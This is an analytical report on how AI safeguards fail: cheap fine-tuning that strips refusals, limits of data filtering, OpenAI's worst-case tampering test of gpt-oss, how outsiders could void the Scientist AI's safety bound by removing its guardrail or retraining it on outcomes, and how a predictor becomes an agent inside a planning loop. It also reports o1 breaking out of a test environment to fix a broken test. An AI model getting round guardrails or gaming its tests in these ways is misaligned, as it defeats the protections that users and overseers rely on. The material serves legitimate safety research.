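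The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge at run time. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. However, an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text defeated every defence they tried.

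O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can search for the right paper could read it without the model, so the model offers limited extra help. This is convincing for a single fact stated in an abstract, but less so for a long project in which the model has to decide what to look up and how to combine what it finds. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the same is true of large models. Until someone runs that test, it is hard to say how well filtering protects against misuse when a model has a search tool.

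Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. It has not reliably made models less toxic or less willing to comply with harmful requests, perhaps because these tendencies do not depend on precise facts. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore no obvious way to reduce the hacking risk from models such as GLM-5.3.

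Removing only part of the relevant training data may achieve little, even in biology. When OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss, it cut several biology datasets by about half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut. When a fact appears in many documents, removing half of them will usually leave some that contain it.

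Even a thorough filter loses its value once another developer publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Tampering needed or withstood in tests | Order of cost to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Willingness to answer | Undone by ten to a few dozen examples | Under $1 in the cheapest test |
| Unlearning | Access to knowledge already learned | Often undone by fewer than 100 examples; the best methods last several hundred steps | Minutes, and at most tens of dollars |
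| Filtered training data | What the model learns in the first place | Withstood about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Over $100 for computing, plus perhaps tens of thousands for data |

### OpenAI's worst-case test

If users can remove refusals this cheaply, testing only the released version of a model is a poor guide to what people will be able to do with it. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore made its own harmful versions, which it did not release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, OpenAI defines High as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

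Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests held up. Then they trained it to be as capable as they could make it in biology, using a web browser and expert data, and in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

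They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and did worse on the rest. In tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

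The hacking results were weaker. Extra training barely helped, mostly because the model managed its time badly, misused tools and stopped too soon. More practice at hacking did not fix these problems. The model failed every exercise on a simulated network unless given hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that it did not reach High in either field, and the company released the model.

The test has several weaknesses, which Wallace and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They used simple scaffolds and did not try restoring the biology documents left out of training, so a real attacker might get further. They also did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's advance over them, and OpenAI was judging its own product. The method is still sound because the tester names an attacker and a budget, seriously attempts what that attacker would do, and compares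 the result with what people can already download.

Such an assessment goes out of date because the weights stay public while training methods and scaffolds improve. Nobody has measured how fast harmful fine-tuning gets cheaper. If methods became three times as efficient each year and computing prices fell by a factor of 1.35, work that cost $1 million in August 2025 would cost about $250,000 a year later. Assessors could allow for this by testing with a larger budget than any attacker is likely to have at the time of release.

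Comparing a new model with existing ones also becomes less reassuring over time. Each release may add only a little risk to what is already available, but several releases can raise the total to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

### Who has followed OpenAI's example

Few developers have reported similar tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of the ten most downloaded families of open-weight language models released between January and October 2025. The developers of six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two. None mentioned training models to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss's developer reported tampering tests. Developers may have done work that they did not report, but outsiders cannot rely on it.

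The American company Thinking Machines published Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes its approach as robust safety testing, staged releases and research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released Inkling's full weights at once but held back those of a smaller model until testing was complete. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the model's documentation much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

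The clearest sign of a developing norm comes from China, in a framework that Tse and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with staff of Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. The framework calls worst-case testing under harmful fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. It also argues that developers should set the danger threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because others can add to an open model's capabilities and the developer cannot withdraw it. Above that threshold, developers would restrict, stage or suspend the release.

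The framework gives GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Testing by security partners before release is useful, but it is not a worst-case test unless the partners also try to make the model more dangerous.

### Closed models that offer fine-tuning

Some closed models have the same weakness. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers without receiving the weights. Qi and colleagues carried out their ten-example attack on the open-weight model Llama 2 and, through OpenAI's service, on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gomes concludes that restricting the release of weights addresses one route to harmful fine-tuning but leaves the underlying vulnerability in place. He adds that restrictions may push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and he prefers safeguards in the hardware that runs the models.

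He is right that trained refusals are fragile wherever customers can fine-tune a model. But closed weights allow other safeguards. A company that hosts a model can monitor use, close accounts, inspect the training data customers submit and test the modified models. Customers also cannot pass on copies of the weights. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues say had over 3 million downloads a month.

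These advantages depend on the company using them. Customers can disguise harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues list detecting it reliably as an unsolved problem. A company can avoid much of the risk by not offering fine-tuning on its most dangerous models, or by offering it only to vetted customers. If it sells fine-tuning to anyone with few checks, keeping the weights secret still lets it withdraw a model, but does much less to prevent misuse in the meantime.

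The law does little to make companies run such checks. Gomes notes that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. Removing refusals takes so little compute that it falls below any threshold for a significant change, whether the model is open or closed.

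## What a goal-free predictor guarantees, and what voids the guarantee

A goal-free design such as the Scientist AI is meant to prevent loss of control, whereas trained refusals and filtered data are meant to keep dangerous help from people who would misuse it. The design's safety bound, set out in a paper Bengio and colleagues revised in July 2026, limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound depends on conditions that the developer controls, and anyone who obtains the weights can drop most of them.

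### From raw text to a guarded answer

Language models learn from text by people who lie, flatter or fear for their lives. The Scientist AI's developers would rewrite such text before training. For example, if a Flat Earth Society web page states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset would record that the society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The developers would state as fact only direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven results, and would record everything else as who said what, where and when. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation and specify what it has to achieve, but they give no finished algorithm for it.

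The predictor then learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Given the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, it might return 0.05, to take an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *y* is the statement, *x* is the context of the question, *D*ₙ is a dataset of *n* records, and *P*₀ is the prior, or starting assumptions. The prior gives simpler explanations higher probability. Bengio and colleagues (2025) calculated that a theory needing 10 extra bits to describe starts out 1,024 times less probable. Training error reaches zero only when every answer matches the posterior.

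The predictor must also learn to judge unverified claims. Training makes it treat the truth of each recorded claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it. A false claim needs another explanation, such as a mistake or a lie.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior and the data, and not on the effects those answers would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or too little computing power to approximate the posterior.

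The last component is a scaffold that decides which answers to release. It includes a guardrail, which asks the same predictor how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of *H*, a harmful event that the designers have defined. The guardrail works in log-odds, where logit *p* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and calculates

Δ = logit *Q*(*H* | answer released) − logit *Q*(*H* | answer withheld),

with *Q* standing for the predictor's estimate and any negative result counting as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the user gets no prediction.

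In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If we assume the chance of harm without an answer is 1%, Δ is about 3.7, and the system would withhold the answer at any cautious setting. However, the same predictor supplies both the answers and the estimates of harm, so the guardrail lets harmful answers through if the predictor consistently underestimates harm.

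### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor might learn to underestimate harm if training rewarded it for doing so. LawZero compares the problem to a footballer playing for Brazil at the World Cup who has to forecast the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A predictor could learn the same strategy if its developers rewarded it for forecasts that came true after people had acted on them.

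Consequence-invariant training removes that reward. The developers fix the dataset in advance and score the predictor only on how well its answers fit what the dataset supports, so nothing that happens after an answer goes out can change the score. Developers also may not choose between saved versions of the predictor based on how well each performed in use. They may add a record of what happened to the dataset for a later training run, where it counts as ordinary evidence.

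The predictor can still account for the effects of its own answers, such as how traders would react to a published share-price forecast. Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, as when a warning of a bank run starts one and a reassurance prevents it. The scaffold must then select one using explicit rules that people can audit, so that the choice isn't left to the predictor.

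The formal definition uses symmetry. If the prior treats two futures as equally likely, the training process must treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with those futures swapped. Bengio and colleagues work through a case in which a number moves up or down by one at each step and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with this symmetry that pulled the number towards +5 on one side of zero would have to pull it equally towards −5 on the other, so it couldn't drive the number to +5 from every starting point. It could still hold the number at zero, which is its own mirror image. Outsiders would struggle to confirm from the predictor's answers alone that its developers had trained it this way.

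### The bound

Even without a reward for steering, training might stumble on a dangerous predictor by chance. The definition of "dangerous" compares two policies: answering questions behind the guardrail, and never answering at all. A predictor is dangerous if the first policy raises the log-odds of *H* above the second by more than a set limit, A_safe. The theorem states that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

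Bengio and colleagues define the two terms by sorting all possible predictors into bands by training error, so that those in one band are about equally far from the posterior. Some share of the randomly initialised predictors in each band would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such share in any band. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times larger training can make a band's dangerous share at any point.

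The bound holds because the dangerous share of each band during training is at most C_bad times its initial value, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it cannot exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

Suppose one in a billion predictors in the worst band is dangerous, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out. We cannot calculate either term directly for a real system, so the guarantee depends on the arguments that both are small.

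The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical moments in its conversations with each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

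0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They describe the 1% as illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But the calculated share of dangerous predictors is so small because the calculation treats errors as independent. A predictor with one wrong belief, such as that a certain style of persuasion is harmless, might misjudge all 10,000 moments for the same reason. The share of dangerous predictors could then be close to 1%, and the bound would be useless if training multiplied that share by 100.

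The paper argues that systematic errors would be rare among predictors that fit the data equally well, because a false belief of this kind would conflict with paraphrases, implications and other evidence in the data, and so raise the training error. This is persuasive for beliefs with many implications, but less so for a narrow error about one kind of harm. The paper concedes in an appendix that harmful errors may not be rare if they barely affect the training error.

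The case for a small C_bad is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through an accidental correlation. That is a good reason to expect C_bad to be modest, but it doesn't give a value. Researchers could at least try to refute the claims by training many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would disprove a small R_shell, though an empty search would not prove it.

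Readers who reject the argument about C_bad can fall back on a simpler one. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the posterior, and a guarded system built on it should become as safe as one built on the posterior itself. But this gives no protection during training, and nobody knows how much computing power is enough.

### Which premises an outsider can break

The full safety case needs small values of C_bad and R_shell, and it also needs a guardrail that is good enough even when the predictor is perfectly honest. The guardrail checks answers individually, and many answers that each fall just below α might together do serious harm. Bengio and colleagues leave it to whoever deploys the system to show that this won't happen. The theorem also measures risk by what the data support. If the data give no sign of a hazard, an honest predictor will miss it, and so will the guardrail.

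| Premise | Status | How an outsider breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of training error | Argued | Removing the guardrail changes which predictors count as dangerous |
| Training hardly favours dangerous predictors | Argued from consequence-invariant training | Training on the results of the predictor's actions |
| The guardrail keeps total risk within the limit | Assumed | Removing the guardrail or raising α |
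| The scaffold follows explicit, audited rules | Required of the developer | Replacing the scaffold |
| All training text is contextualised | Required, with no finished method | Fine-tuning on ordinary text |
| Nobody has rigged the data or the prior | Assumed | Retraining on data chosen to steer the answers |

Removing the guardrail takes the least work because the guardrail is a separate step in the software. The theorem remains true, but it applies to the guarded system, which the outsider is no longer running. The predictor still has no aims of its own and its answers are still honest, but the user can now see that the toxin recipe has a 55% chance of working. An outsider can get the same result with the guardrail in place by setting α very high or redefining *H* to cover almost nothing.

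Replacing the scaffold can turn the whole system into an agent while the predictor stays the same. Critics of the design point out that a program that merely rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays whichever move it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may be agentic even if its predictor is not, and their requirement that the scaffold follow audited rules is meant to keep any goals visible. An outsider has no reason to meet that requirement. Keeping the original guardrail inside the new scaffold would only partly help, because the guardrail compares acting with doing nothing, and an agent halfway through a task may cause harm by stopping. Such an agent needs a safe action to fall back on, which somebody has to design.

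Training the predictor on the results of its actions does more lasting damage than the first two changes. Suppose an outsider connects it to a scaffold, sees which answers lead to success and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. The training signal now depends on consequences, so the reason for expecting a small C_bad is gone. Bengio and colleagues say that this kind of training "leaves the setting analyzed here". The developer could restore the guarantee after the first two changes by putting the original software back around the original weights, but reinstalling the guardrail would not be enough after this one, because it relies on harm estimates from a predictor that may have learned to distort them.

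Fine-tuning on ordinary chat transcripts would break a different premise, since the predictor would again be learning to imitate people. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples is enough to remove a chatbot's trained refusals, but nobody has measured how much would give a predictor goals.

The theorem applies only to a predictor trained solely on contextualised data, so it also does not cover the developers' own shorter-term plan. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed to start by fine-tuning an existing language model as a guardrail for other AI systems, and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later.

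### What the developers leave out

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the result, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. It excludes misuse, agents that people build on the predictor, and one-off honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues also exclude hostile queries and groups of interacting predictors.

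They also do not fully solve the problem of hidden knowledge. A network might hold information that it cannot express in the statements it uses to explain its answers. They argue that a concealed goal would still have to show up either in those explanations or as a pattern of wrong harm estimates, so the question is again whether such patterns are rare.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that bad actors might turn the predictor into an agent for military or economic purposes. They described doing this by questioning it in a loop and including fresh observations in each new question, which supplies the memory the predictor lacks.

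They also saw a danger in just asking the predictor for plans. The plans most likely to achieve a goal may resemble those of an agent trained to maximise a reward, including steps that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. This can happen even if the predictor itself was never trained with a reward. They proposed guardrails, security around the system, and laws and treaties as defences, and stressed that technical measures alone would not be enough. They also wrote that humanity might eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself, partly because hostile actors could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent.

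Commercial pressure, like malice, pushes people to add an agentic scaffold to the predictor. Critics argue that a system that cannot run experiments or look for information will fall behind agents that can. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can search databases, run code and call other tools while the predictor stays disinterested. This addresses the worry about usefulness, but it means the competitive version of the product will probably have an agentic scaffold, which the theorem doesn't cover. LawZero says it is now researching such extensions, which will need their own safety argument.

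### When the honest answer is a recipe

Suppose a user asks how to cure cancer, and the most promising approach is to build a powerful AI agent. An honest predictor would say so and might explain how. Critics see this as a basic flaw because the predictor has no goals, yet a user who follows its true answer ends up with the kind of system the design was supposed to avoid.

The predictor returns the probability that a statement is true but doesn't generate plans, so someone has to propose a plan first. This is a limited safeguard, because another AI model can write thousands of candidate plans for the predictor to rank.

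A better reply is that a predictor whose answer involves building an agent poses a different danger from an agent with a hidden goal. Such an agent chooses its answers to bring about its goal, and will choose different ones if people try to stop it. An honest predictor gives the same estimate whatever the reader intends to do with it. If it describes a plan to build an agent, that is because the evidence favours the plan, and people can still reject it. The harm then comes through a human decision, so before releasing the answer, the guardrail estimates what the reader is likely to do with it, as in the toxin example, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

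This reply works as long as the operator runs the guardrail and has defined *H* broadly enough to include somebody building a dangerous agent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right harmful event is very difficult, and they do not try to settle how to do it. The reply fails against a user who has the weights and no guardrail.

The protection can also weaken while the guardrail works as designed, because the guardrail counts only the harm that an answer adds. Suppose a downloadable model makes it easy to get instructions for building a dangerous agent, so the chance of harm is 29.5% if the predictor doesn't answer and 30% if it does. Δ is then only about 0.02, compared with 3.7 in the toxin example, and the guardrail may well release the answer. Releasing that one answer is reasonable, since withholding it would prevent very little harm, but a guardrail with a fixed threshold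 will release more answers as other developers publish more capable models.

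## Turning a predictor into an agent

Someone who wants a predictor to pursue a goal can put it inside a planning loop or train it further. The loop requires only query access, the ability to send questions and read the answers. Further training requires either the weights or a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers. Keeping the weights secret makes retraining hard but doesn't stop a customer from building a loop.

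### The planning loop

Suppose a user wants a company's website to load twice as fast, and has a predictor that returns only probabilities. A short program can run the project:

1. List some candidate actions, such as compressing the images or moving to another server.
2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely the site is to reach the target speed if the program takes that action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
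4. Add the result to the description of the situation, and start again.

The question in step 2 specifies the goal, and a line of code in step 3 makes the choice by picking the largest number, without any change to the predictor.

The question has to be about causes. Sites that hire a speed consultant may be slower than average because slow sites are more likely to need one. A prediction based only on this correlation would make hiring the consultant look like a mistake. Bengio and colleagues designed the Scientist AI to answer causal questions because its guardrail has to estimate how much an action would raise the chance of harm. A planner can use the same calculation to find the action that would do most for the user's goal. Developers therefore can't remove the ability that the loop relies on without also disabling the guardrail, so they can only refuse to answer such questions for outsiders.

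If the program chooses one action at a time, it can miss a good plan that starts badly, such as taking the site down for a day to rebuild it. It can look further ahead by scoring whole sequences of actions, but the number of sequences grows quickly. With 20 options at each step, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible three-step sequences. To reduce computation, the program can keep only the five best partial plans at each step and extend those.

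| Steps ahead | Questions to score every sequence | Questions if the program keeps the best five | Questions if it chooses one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 220 | 60 |
| 10 | about 10 trillion | 920 | 200 |

If each question cost a tenth of a cent, the full three-step search would cost $8 and the full ten-step search about $10 billion. Keeping only five plans at each step cuts the cost of the ten-step search to 92 cents, but it may discard the best plan early. Searching again after every action multiplies these costs by the number of actions. An operator might notice thousands of questions that differ in a single clause, unless the user spreads them over many accounts.

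Errors also build up over a long task. If each action works 99% of the time and any failure ruins the project, a task of ten actions succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰) and a task of a hundred about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Step 4 of the loop helps because the program can detect that an action failed and try something else. If it repairs nine failures in ten, reliability rises to 99.9% per action, and a task of a hundred actions succeeds about 90% of the time.

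Searching more widely can make the loop overconfident, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Suppose 20 plans each have a 50% chance of success, and the predictor's estimates are typically off by 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best-looking plan will appear to have about a 59% chance. With 8,000 equally good plans, that figure rises to about 69%. Searching more widely still helps when some plans are better than others and the predictor is accurate enough to tell them apart.

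### The tool-AI debate

People have argued for years over how much safer it is to leave out step 3. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticised the organisation now called MIRI for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, but a tool then explains the result to the user, while an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the step after it in nearly all modern software, and that they should build advanced AI as a tool.

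The same separation makes a tool easy to convert into an agent, since anyone who controls the software can replace the explaining step with an executing one. Karnofsky answered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power by saying that the right defence was security to stop them from launching unsafe agents. So even in this early version, the safety of a tool depended on controlling who could use it and how.

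Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that no planner can check every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, where the result of every move is known exactly, it took about 30 years to find a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A planner for open-ended problems would need an inventive way to generate options, which Karnofsky's description left out. The objection also applies to turning a predictor into an agent, because "list some candidate actions" may be the hardest line of the loop to write.

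Yudkowsky also doubted that human approval would keep a tool safe. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists may be unable to check that the protein will fold as predicted. If developers instead score the planner's explanations by how people respond, it may learn to manipulate them. He borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The planner replies that death is certain, the patient gives up, and the disease is gone at no cost. An honest predictor would not choose an answer for that effect, but a loop built on it could if it were able to send messages to the patient and its goal were badly worded.

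In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that even safe tools will lose out to agents, partly because human involvement slows tools down. If human review takes up half the time needed for a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. In chess, teams of one human and one computer once beat computers alone, but from about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided their games. Gwern adds that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

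The economic part of this argument has held up well, since the leading companies now sell their models as agents. The part about intelligence is weaker against a design like the Scientist AI. Many of Gwern's examples are choices inside a computation, such as attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant part of its input. A predictor can make such choices without being rewarded for changing the world. The Scientist AI also has a component called the Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements that might help to answer a question, much as a mathematician sketches a proof before judging a conjecture. The Scientist AI is at a disadvantage when it needs experiments, because someone else has to choose and run them.

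Yudkowsky later argued that AI tools may become agents even while their developers control them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to fix a broken test. But o1's developers had rewarded it for solving problems, a kind of reward that consequence-invariant training is designed to avoid, so the example is better evidence about what happens when an outsider retrains a predictor for results.

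A related worry is that goal-free systems could make the first capable agents more dangerous. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that good planners would accumulate and then become available to agents all at once. It raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents so that they arrive before the planners get too good. The worry seems justified, since a stronger predictor gives a bigger jump in capability when somebody turns it into an agent. But the remedy is hard to accept because it deliberately brings the danger forward, and an operator can limit the jump by restricting who may query the predictor.

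### What scaffolds add

A planning loop is one kind of scaffold. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) expressed the benefits of scaffolds and similar additions as equivalent increases in training compute. If a model trained with *C* FLOP performs as well with the addition as a plain model trained with *C*′ FLOP, the compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

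An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but made each answer cost about 80 times as much. In the technique closest to a planning loop, a model trained to rate solutions picked the best of 100 candidates. This had a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics test, but each answer cost 200 times as much as usual. Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments, and each figure applies only to the test used.

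SWE-agent, published in 2024, is a scaffold that gives a model tools for reading and changing code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports large gains from both better models and better scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In a version of SWE-agent with extra tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.0% of the problems and the later Claude Opus 4 solved 73.2%. GPT-4o solved 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in another scaffold, Agentless.

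*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 15.6 percentage points between a model's best and worst scaffolds on the public leaderboard for the same test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranged from 33.6% to 63.4% across nine scaffolds. Some of this variation comes from changes in the scaffolds themselves. One company submitted the same model in nominally the same scaffold three times, and it solved 198, then 277, then 314 problems.

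Leaderboards make it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, because most models appear in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) therefore looked at 35 submissions in which every model had run in several scaffolds and every scaffold with several models. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. With so few submissions, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. A larger test of command-line tasks gave a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4%.

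The research organisation METR estimates the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared commercial coding scaffolds with METR's own. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, lets the model act, read the result and act again. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's more elaborate Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison may understate how useful the commercial products are, because companies design them for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks involve no human user. Still, the results suggest that an outsider can get most of a model's ability without copying a commercial scaffold.

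A poor scaffold can still greatly lower a model's score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, when testers moved them from SWE-agent to a general-purpose scaffold. The effect also varies by task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings matched across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and found 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results but only 0.15 on a test of using websites. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that early scaffolds often worked badly with later models.

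These comparisons mostly set one scaffold against another, using models that developers had trained to follow instructions and, in recent cases, to use tools. None of them shows how well a pure predictor would act inside a loop, where it would depend on the scaffold for everything except judgement. The scaffold's 14% share describes differences between working agents, so it would seriously underestimate what a loop contributes to a predictor that isn't an agent without one.

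### The cost of training a model to act

An outsider with the weights can put some of the missing skill into the model. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task, a program scores the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. DeepSeek used this method alone to turn a base model, which had only learned to predict text, into a reasoner called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each a reward *r*, mostly for being correct. The training signal for answer *i* was

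*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Without being shown how to reason, the model improved its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and began checking and revising its own work far more often.

The reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Training the base model, DeepSeek-V3, had taken 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 2.3 million hours if one of these chips performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The reinforcement learning therefore added around 4% to the chip time.

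R1-Zero answers questions, though, and does not carry out long tasks. Its training involved about 5.3 million answers, at roughly 4 cents each. Training an agent costs more, because each attempt can involve hundreds of steps and real software. AISI estimated that one long attack with GLM-5.2 would cost $46, and at that price 5.3 million attempts would cost about $245 million. A careful developer would need fewer attempts and would pay less than the advertised price, but R1-Zero's training cost is still a poor guide to the cost of training an agent.

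Training an agent on demonstrations takes less compute. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model GLM-4.5 on 78 examples of software and research work. The examples were full records of reasoning, tool use and results, and averaged 42,400 tokens. Four doctoral students produced them with GPT-5, repeating each task until it succeeded. The model's score on AgencyBench, a test of long tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through the examples takes at most 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's compute threshold.

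AgencyBench has only ten tasks, which makes that result look less impressive. One task, building a browser version of the board game Gomoku, is also the paper's example of the kind of request behind its demonstrations, so the training may have resembled the test. On the seven other tests, with command-line tools available to both models, the average rose only from 42.1% to 45.6%. Both models did better without the tools, at 48.7% and 49.7%, so giving a model more ways to act doesn't always help it.

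Conversion depends most on the starting model. The makers of GLM-4.5 had already trained it for tool use, so the 78 examples probably drew out and sharpened skills it had. The choice of examples also mattered. When Xiao and colleagues trained the same model on 260 examples from another collection, its AgencyBench score fell to 29.2%, and training it instead on 10,000 examples of coding work raised the score only to 47.8%. Teaching a model a skill it lacks is different from removing a chatbot's refusals, which can take only a handful of examples.

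### Whether a pure predictor would convert as easily

Every model in these experiments learned by imitating human text, and most had some training in following instructions or taking actions. A finished Scientist AI would have neither. Whether that would make it hard to turn into an agent depends on which of an agent's abilities it lacks.

Ideas for what to do next are probably the easiest part to replace. The predictor has to model what people write, because most of its data records who wrote what. A program could query it for the probability that a skilled engineer facing a certain problem typed a certain command, and build up a proposal one word at a time. Bengio and colleagues say that questions phrased this way reveal only what a human would say, which is enough for this purpose. An operator can refuse questions about how people would behave, as LawZero suggests for a public version.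 The method would also take a great many queries.

It would be simpler to let a downloadable agent propose actions and use the predictor to choose among them. If the program overrides the agent only when the predictor rates another option much higher, the pair should seldom do much worse than the agent alone. Each better open-weight agent therefore raises the minimum performance of a converted predictor. The predictor's judgement helps most where it has much more knowledge than any downloadable model.

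Practice is harder to replace. In OpenAI's hacking tests, gpt-oss still used tools and time poorly even after extra practice. It had been trained to use tools, so a predictor that had never used any might do worse. In a loop, the predictor also faces situations created by its own earlier choices, including half-finished and botched work that its training data may hardly cover. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise in those situations, but consequence-invariant training rules that out. If the developers added records of past loops to later datasets, however, each new predictor would be better at predicting how such loops go, and so would be a better planner.

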